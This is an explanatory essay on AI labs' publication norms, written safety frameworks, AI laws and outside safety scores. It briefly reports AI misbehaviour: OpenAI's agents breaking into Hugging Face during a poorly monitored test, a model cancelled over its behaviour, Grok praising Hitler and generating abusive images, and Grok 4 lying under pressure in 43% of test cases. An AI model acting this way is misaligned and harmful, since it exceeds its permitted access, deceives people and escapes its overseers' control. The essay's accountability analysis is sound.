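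Meta released model weights more freely than OpenAI or Google. Its research group, FAIR, had published openly since 2013. In February 2023 Meta offered the language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone leaked it online within about a week. Meta released the next version for general use that July. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg explained that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would its competitors', because Meta did not make its money by selling access to them. His case for openness was sincere, but Meta followed it only as long as the business reasons held. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 its new superintelligence group released its first model, Muse Spark, without the weights, and said it hoped to open later versions.

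### Anthropic and DeepSeek

Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, went on to help found Anthropic. The new company began with the caution about publishing that OpenAI had been testing. In March 2023, Anthropic explained that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It did publish its work on safety and on how models work internally.

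Anthropic has kept its commitment to withhold capability research better than OpenAI kept its promise, but Anthropic's commitment has also been easier to keep. Withholding this research protects the public if Anthropic is right about the danger, and it certainly protects Anthropic's sales. Outsiders learn more from cases where safety and business interests conflict. For example, Anthropic published Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, though it could have left the advice out and few people would have known.

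The boundary between the two kinds of research is also blurry. Training models on people's judgments began as safety work and later helped make chatbots worth paying for. A company that decides for itself which findings count as safety research can apply that label broadly or narrowly.

DeepSeek, which the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in China in 2023, treated openness as a strategy from the beginning and published the weights of its first models within months. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly, and that a company's lasting strength is its people, whom openness helps to attract. Sutskever made a similar argument for openness in 2016, but Liang, unlike him, did not plan to stop being open later.

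As a newcomer behind other developers, DeepSeek at first had little to lose by publishing its methods, and free weights won it users who might never have paid an unknown company. In January 2025 it released R1, the reasoning model that worried Altman, with its weights and a paper on its training method. The original paper said little about safety, and DeepSeek added more only when reviewers for *Nature* asked for it. DeepSeek therefore disclosed more than OpenAI about how it had built its model, but less about the model's risks.

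### Seven hundred proofs and a withheld attack

OpenAI's largest scientific release came in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company had begun training a new internal model on August 28, and by September 8 the model had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. OpenAI then took advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to publish such results.

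On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems from an unreleased model. In August it had published ten results from another unreleased model, in manuscripts that *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says people prepared with the model's help. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the October release included computer-checkable versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an estimate that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's most powerful mode. OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had given the model, which companies seldom volunteer. There were about 4,000, so roughly nine in ten led to nothing OpenAI published.

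OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), and a spokesperson described correction as part of an iterative process.

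A group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect the subject from AI called OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI-generated math papers a display of power, said nobody had asked for it and urged colleagues to stop working with the company. The mathematician Terence Tao reposted the statement, though he is not opposed to AI. In an interview quoted by Willison (2026), he looked forward to large collaborations between people and machines. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that other researchers objected to the model being closed. The two complaints are compatible, because OpenAI had published findings faster than people could read them and kept private the model they would need to do such work themselves. Without the model, readers can check a proof but not whether the model drew on someone's unpublished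 ideas.

Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld nearly all the details of their security discoveries. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. The statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

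The same company could reasonably do both, because a wrong proof only wastes readers' time until its author corrects it, while nobody can withdraw a method of attack once others have learned it. In its 2024 comment to the government, OpenAI had already cited security researchers' custom of temporarily withholding flaws so that defenders can repair their systems. Defenders usually need to know which system is weak, but the remedy here is to adopt the newer standards whichever algorithm is at fault, so naming it would probably have helped attackers more than defenders.

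The motive for secrecy still isn't entirely clear, because methods that find such weaknesses would also be valuable to a competitor. But each company gave up the credit it could have claimed for being first, and Anthropic had recently published papers on another branch of cryptography, which it says are unrelated. Both facts suggest that the motive was safety. If it was, the companies should be willing to publish much more once most of the world has moved to the new standards, which will be a better test.

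### Why these norms can change in a week

A company can stop publishing overnight because withholding research takes no new skill. Dean only had to tell his staff. To start red-teaming, a company has to find experts, give them access and learn to use their reports. Learning of this kind makes other practices hard to abandon, but it does little to protect openness.

Competitors also benefit from what a company publishes, even if they publish nothing themselves. Suppose five developers each make a discovery that would be worth 8 points to every rival, and publishing it would reduce the discoverer's lead by 5 points. If all five publish, each gains 32 points from the others' discoveries and loses 5, for a net gain of 27. A company that keeps its discovery private while the others publish gains the full 32. If nobody publishes, nobody gains anything, but a company that published alone would lose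 5 points.

If publishing also attracts researchers worth 6 points, a company does better by 1 point if it publishes, whatever the others do. If product sales then grow and the loss from giving up a lead rises from 5 points to 7, withholding becomes better by 1 point. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a modest change in the market can reverse several companies' policies at about the same time, even if no one's beliefs about science or safety have changed.

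Outsiders may not notice for years that a company is withholding research. They knew about GPT-2's missing weights because OpenAI announced them, but a paper that an internal reviewer has stopped leaves no public trace. Transparency scores can cover only what outsiders know to ask about. The public learns about suppressed work mostly from people who leave. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had quit OpenAI after concluding that its economic research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI replied that it had expanded that research. Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts without seeing the unpublished drafts.

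Researchers are the main source of pressure to publish, since many of them want to and their careers have long depended on it. Apple, one of the most secretive companies in the industry, began letting its AI researchers publish in 2016, after its silence had made it hard to recruit them. One former DeepMind scientist told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is a career killer for a researcher. Miles Brundage gave OpenAI's limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving. OpenAI's alignment research blog, which opened with the post *Hello World*, partly addresses these concerns by providing a place for early or narrow work that the company otherwise would not have published.

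This pressure depends on researchers having somewhere else to go. When Google, Meta and several universities all let good researchers publish, a secretive employer lost recruits. Once most of the leading developers hold back their best methods, a researcher who resigns over publication may also lose access to the largest models. The wish to publish applies to dangerous results as much as to safe ones. The researchers who found the weaknesses in December may have had to put aside the most important papers of their careers.

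## Written safety policies and the laws that bind them

A written policy is harder to drop unnoticed than a publication norm, because nobody has written down exactly what the company will share under the norm. The most important kind of written policy is the safety framework, in which an AI developer lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and the tests, safeguards and decisions that each one requires.

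Suppose the imaginary company turns its Thursday meeting into a rule. The head of testing is now responsible for it. Any model trained with twice the computing power of the last one requires a meeting, so nobody can avoid it by calling the launch a minor update. The company publishes a summary of each meeting, which outsiders can compare with the rule. But tests go out of date, so the rule also needs a procedure for amending it. Managers can use that procedure to weaken the rule without breaking it, by amending it before it gets in their way.

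In an October 2024 review of its first year with a written safety policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Without a written deadline, outsiders would probably never have heard of the delay. Anthropic reasonably argued that the three-month interval led to rushed tests and extended it to six months, but the change also made the rule easier to keep.

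### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for work with dangerous germs, required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the policy's central promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

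| Versions | Main capability thresholds | Required safeguards | Who can approve exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Substantial help with catastrophic misuse; early signs of acting autonomously | Listed measures for each safety level | In an extreme emergency, Anthropic, after consulting governments |
| 2.0–2.2 (2024–2025) | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automation of AI research | Standards that say what the safeguards must achieve | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for interim measures that protect equally well |
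| 3.0–3.4 (2026) | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Company plans, with stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasons for most of the changes. Version 2.0 replaced prespecified tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because the company's best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. If a model showed an early ability to survive and copy itself without human help, the company would now test it further but would not automatically have to adopt stricter safeguards. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, lowered Anthropic's score because the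 new rules were less precise. Both sides had a point, since a fixed test can become useless, but outsiders can see much more easily that a company has failed a test than that it has made a poor argument.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programs, and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not naturally emerge in neat groups.

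Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. Under this version, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing its weights. This may be right, but Anthropic should expect people to doubt its reasons when it narrows a standard just before it has to meet it.

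### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0, in February 2026, changed the basis of the policy. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argued that the total risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

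Anthropic added several duties in exchange. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It must also set safety goals in a public roadmap, so outsiders can see whether it later lowers them. For example, in February it promised to develop an internal method of attacking its own safeguards by January 2027. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this goal as completed on October 6, 2026. Outsiders can check the date and the wording, but they can't verify that the method works as well as the bug bounty participants did.

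Critics said that Anthropic had dropped its most important promise. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without clear thresholds, danger might rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm. The timing gave critics another reason for suspicion, because two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. It had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

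Jared Kaplan replied in the same article that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. The company had also warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them, so the old promise was not quite as firm as many readers thought.

Anthropic's argument is sound if a lone pause would take a careful developer out of the race without slowing anyone else. It fails if the pause would persuade rivals or governments to act, or if Anthropic's own models are part of the reason others hurry. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that no developer had yet had to make this choice. When OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, neither paused alone, but both had just had accidents with their models, which gave them their own reasons to stop.

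### One promise through nine versions

The table follows the promise not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | Change from the version before |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause if safeguards were not ready | Starting point |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same, unless a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Reworded and weakened |
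| 2.1, March 2025 | The same | Kept |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The same, but ASL-3 security covered fewer attackers | Kept in words, weakened in effect |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay only if Anthropic clearly led, or if all relevant competitors had strong safeguards | Removed as a general promise; a narrower one added |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a reminder that Anthropic could pause in other cases | Reworded |
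| 3.2, April 2026 | The same | Kept |
| 3.3, May 2026 | The same | Kept |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, with a new definition of the capability that triggers it | Reworded, with a narrower trigger |

The two situations in version 3.0 leave a large gap. If Anthropic is well ahead, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it must match them. But it has not promised to delay in a close race with even one careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

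The later versions also strengthened the policy in some ways. Version 3.2 let the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. If the company justifies a decision largely by the risks its rivals are already creating, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic gave up a promise about what it would do, but it added checks on how it decides. These checks could protect the public well if the people who carry them out are willing to say no.

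Version 3.4 of the policy also narrowed access to the complete risk reports, and Anthropic gave its continuing growth as one reason to restrict sensitive information. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary security clearance could read the complete reports. They now get a lightly redacted version, and the policy guarantees the unredacted text only to a minimum of 200 employees, which is less than 4% of the company's staff.

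### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making two ordinary years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a model's effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, so it would have to grow about 81-fold. Version 3.4 adds that the threshold is not met if AI is only keeping progress from slowing down.

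METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. In the policy's example, that would mean growth of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, and AI progress probably can't be measured that precisely. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

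On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model did not seem to have met the threshold. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models." Both statements can be true because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed. Including expected acceleration is sensible, since a company that waits for proof of faster progress may get it only after the faster models exist.

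Zinner found the announcement in an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, but found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A law meant to protect investors thus produced an important safety disclosure. Outsiders still cannot check the forecast behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

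Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to several plans, including keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats. Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is much stricter and would probably require security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing model weights. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required Anthropic itself to have roughly that kind of security, and to restrict its work until it complied.

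On November 30, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up. In the essay announcing the pause, Dario Amodei described the company's latest steps as voluntary. He therefore chose to do part of what the 2023 policy would have required under some conditions. Employees and customers can see that he took the risk seriously, but they have no written condition for when the pause should end. The company plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

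### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

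The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, but no longer covers persuasion. A model with high capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with critical capability needs them during development too. Fortune (2025) contrasts this with the old rule against releasing any model rated above medium risk. The old ratings already took safeguards into account, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI could always have released a dangerous model if its safeguards lowered the rating enough.

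The clause about competitors was a bigger change. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective. These limits are useful, particularly the duty to announce, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them, probably while it was losing customers.

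Reactions to the new version were mixed. Steven Adler was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework but, according to Obsolete, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped a promise to test versions specially trained to be good at dangerous tasks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework covers only specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. The later cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra over its behavior supports his objection.

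It has also been hard to tell who is responsible for the framework. OpenAI originally had its Preparedness team maintain it. The team's first head moved to other work in July 2024, and his successor left the post the following spring. OpenAI then put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance, with chairs who serve one-year terms. A former employee told *Obsolete*, "I could never really tell what we had promised." In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the company disputes this and says the team still exists.

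*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework that same month. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework's Critical level. The rewrite will be a good test of the process because OpenAI now knows both the drawbacks its rule can have and what can happen without enough safeguards.

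Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm, and the company tests models for early warnings that they are approaching these levels. The first version was mostly a plan. The second, in February 2025, recommended security measures for particular levels and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. Google DeepMind wrote in it that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The third, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks covered and extended safety reviews to some large internal uses.

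Anthropic wrote some allowance for competitors into its policy in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. A shared problem and one another's example explain this better than the lasting influence of how each company was founded. The same is true of the stricter safeguards all three adopted a few months later.

### What the law adds

GovAI describes safety frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first in the United States. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows it closely. The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI and sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models.

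| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: general-purpose AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers of similarly advanced models | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties normally begin above 10²⁵ operations |
| Required documents | Published safety framework; report with each new model; summaries for the state of risks from internal use | Published safety framework and reports on models | Technical documentation; under the Code of Practice, also a safety framework and a safety report on each of the most advanced models |
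| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | In force since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |

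The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show their compliance another way. The state laws are less secure because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

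Publishing a safety report with each new frontier model began as a voluntary practice and became a legal duty. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying that it was not a frontier model, and Google had yet to publish one on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies had made public commitments about such reports, but nobody could fine them for being late. SB 53 requires the report by the time of release. It also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company can still dispute whether a model is covered but can no longer choose its own definition.

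California also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. Anthropic had already promised in its policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Legal protection is more durable than such a promise because a company can amend its own policy but not a statute.

### Following a policy and having a good one

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, and forbids materially false statements about whether they do. The framework must cover certain subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but developers mostly decide how much to do about each. If the imaginary company writes that two employees will test every model for an afternoon, and they do, the company could comply with much of the law while doing little to protect anyone.

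A company that promises more takes a greater legal risk. Suppose it promises a week of testing for each model, launches 20 models a year and falls short on two of them. It could face penalties of up to $2 million, while a company that promises an afternoon of testing and keeps its promise pays nothing, even though its models receive far less testing. The sums are small for companies of this size, but their lawyers may still advise them to promise less.

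In the first public dispute over SB 53, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the passage was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Whoever was right, the ambiguity had consequences under the law that it would not have had in a voluntary policy, so OpenAI had a reason to write more clearly.

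The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer followed its own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

European law comes closest to requiring a good policy. It requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to proceed only if those risks are acceptable. The companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the EU's AI Office, which can ask for more. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could also be fined up to $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

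Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check companies against their own policies, regulations and industry best practices. An auditor who checked only against a company's own policy could give a perfect score to a company whose policy requires just an afternoon of testing. The annual outside review in Anthropic's policy has this limit, because the reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

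### Whether law can fix a weak practice in place

Laws based on early safety frameworks could preserve their weaknesses. Companies will hire compliance staff, buy software and train regulators around the documents the law requires, and each year of use will make it more expensive to switch to a different approach. Sydow and his colleagues describe these feedbacks, and the state is now adding to them.

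So far, the laws seem to preserve the form of these policies more than their strength. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause on February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not prevent it. A developer that materially changes its legal framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it may still weaken the framework.

Companies have also separated their legal documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect, and says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with such requirements separately. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the rules in California and Europe, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond those rules. Having two documents lets a company try ambitious safeguards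 without making each one a legal duty, but it also lets the company abandon its best practices without breaking the framework that the law enforces.

The compute thresholds written into law may become outdated sooner than the safety policies. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both California's and Europe's thresholds. Today's leading developers would probably still be covered, since they will train larger models, but newcomers with equally dangerous systems might not be. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the European Commission can change its threshold without a new law.

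A law can also remove the reason a company gives for weakening its own policy. Anthropic dropped its promise because it could not bind its competitors, but a law could bind them all. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on self-improving AI, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. Anthropic would benefit commercially if such rules slowed its rivals, particularly while its own releases are on hold. But the law would also make its present restraint a legal requirement, which neither Amodei nor a successor could end by amending a policy.

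## Do founding conditions predict later conduct?

Laws such as SB 53 now push large AI developers to write similar documents, whatever their founders wanted. Until recently, developers could differ much more freely. Outsiders have been scoring those differences since 2023, and the scores allow a rough test of imprinting.

If founding conditions matter, developers whose founders made safety a stated purpose should still behave more carefully years later than other developers, even when they all compete for the same customers and researchers. Similar safety scores for the two groups would count against the theory, as would frequent changes in the companies' rankings, because the effects of founding are supposed to last. The theory would also be in doubt if some present feature of the companies, such as the kind of customer they serve, predicted the scores better than their origins do.

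The test is fair only if someone sorts the companies before looking at the scores. Anthropic clearly belongs in the safety group. OpenAI does too, since its founders feared the technology and set up a nonprofit to keep it beneficial. DeepMind's place is less certain, because its founders worried about the dangers but mainly set out to build general intelligence. Meta started its research group to do open science, and DeepSeek's founder wanted to pursue general AI and share the results. xAI is the hardest to place, and the result of the test depends heavily on which group it is put in.

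### Three sets of scores

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. Staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, with an A worth 4.0.

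*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from, how much computing power a model took and how they enforce their rules for users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but only nine items stayed the same, so part of the fall reflects a harder test.

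In a third study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept eight promises they made in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as red-teaming and protecting model weights. They broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

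| Developer | Founding aim | Safety index, July 2026 (previous grade) | Transparency index, 2023 / 2024 / 2025 | White House promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety research | C+, 2.66 (C+) | 36 / 51 / 46 | 80% |
| OpenAI | AI that benefits everyone | C, 2.28 (C+) | 48 / 49 / 35 | 83% |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the last two columns) | General intelligence, with early concern about risk | C, 2.01 (C) | 40 / 47 / 41 | 77% |
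| Meta | Open research | D+, 1.32 (D) | 54 / 60 / 31 | 67% |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | F, 0.65 (D) | Not scored / not scored / 14 | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | General AI, shared openly | F, 0.47 (D) | Not scored / not scored / 32 | Did not sign |

Except for xAI, the safety index results fit imprinting well. The three developers whose founders worried most about AI's dangers rank in the top three, and the other companies in the index (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) scored between 0.33 and 0.88.

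Part of that fit comes from the grading criteria, however. One indicator rewards a legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit, and another rewards leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Both come close to measuring a company's founding purpose, so a company founded for safety starts with an advantage before reviewers consider its conduct. The institute also has ties to several of these companies. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and xAI did not receive a passing grade despite Musk's gift.

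The transparency index fits the pattern much less well. Meta and OpenAI both started out promising openness. In 2023, they ranked first and second among the six companies that appear in all three editions, but in 2025 they ranked last and second to last. The harder test doesn't explain all of their losses. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report on its Llama 4 model. IBM, which started in 1911 as a maker of tabulating machines, scales and time clocks, has the highest score in the index's history, 95.

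OpenAI and Anthropic came first and second on the White House promises, but Microsoft, which has no comparable founding story, was close behind with 73%. Inflection AI does have such a story, since DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman helped start it in 2022 as a public benefit corporation, yet it scored only 37%. By the time it was scored, Microsoft had hired Suleyman and most of the staff, so the low score may mostly reflect the departure of the people who made the promises.

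### What published documents leave out

All three studies rely largely on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues note that the companies' promises to the White House mostly did not include publishing evidence, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without publicly documenting it.

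Putting effort into answering questions also raises a company's score. The seven companies that wrote their own reports for the transparency index averaged 54, while the six whose reports the researchers had to compile averaged 25. Companies have become less willing to submit reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies it approached for the 2024 edition agreed, but only 30% did for the next one.

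OpenAI's record in the summer of 2026 shows how far a company's practice can differ from its documents. In July, the safety index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that the company was not monitoring properly. The written comments in the index had been a much better guide to what was coming than the grade. The reviewers noted that outside testing of OpenAI's models sometimes finished only after staff were already using them widely, and the institute advised the company to assess internal risks earlier.

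### xAI

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which he signed, calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. He announced the company in July with 11 co-founders, several of them from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. The company's stated goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk also presented this as a safety plan, arguing that a maximally curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting.

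xAI began as a public benefit corporation. CNBC later reported that it had given up that status by May 2024, at a time when Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. In the same month, at a summit in Seoul, xAI promised to publish a safety framework. It produced a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models, and said a final version would follow within three months. It took six.

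Grok 4 came out on July 9, 2025, before the final framework was ready. A day earlier, the version of Grok that answers people on Musk's social network X had praised Hitler. xAI launched the new model without a system card, the report on tests and risks that leading developers normally publish. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to examine. xAI published the system card six weeks after the launch. Google and OpenAI had also neglected such reports that spring.

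On August 20 xAI released its finished framework and a report on Grok 4. The framework allowed xAI to accept a model that lied in just under half of the cases on a test of lying under pressure. Grok 4 lied in 43%, so xAI could release a model that was often dishonest without breaking its own rule.

xAI has since published reports on later models and some of the standing instructions it gives them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found some of its risk thresholds useful, but no procedure that connects them to release decisions and nobody with clear authority to enforce them. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The reviewers also cited the mass generation of sexual images of children with Grok, and failed the company on current harms.

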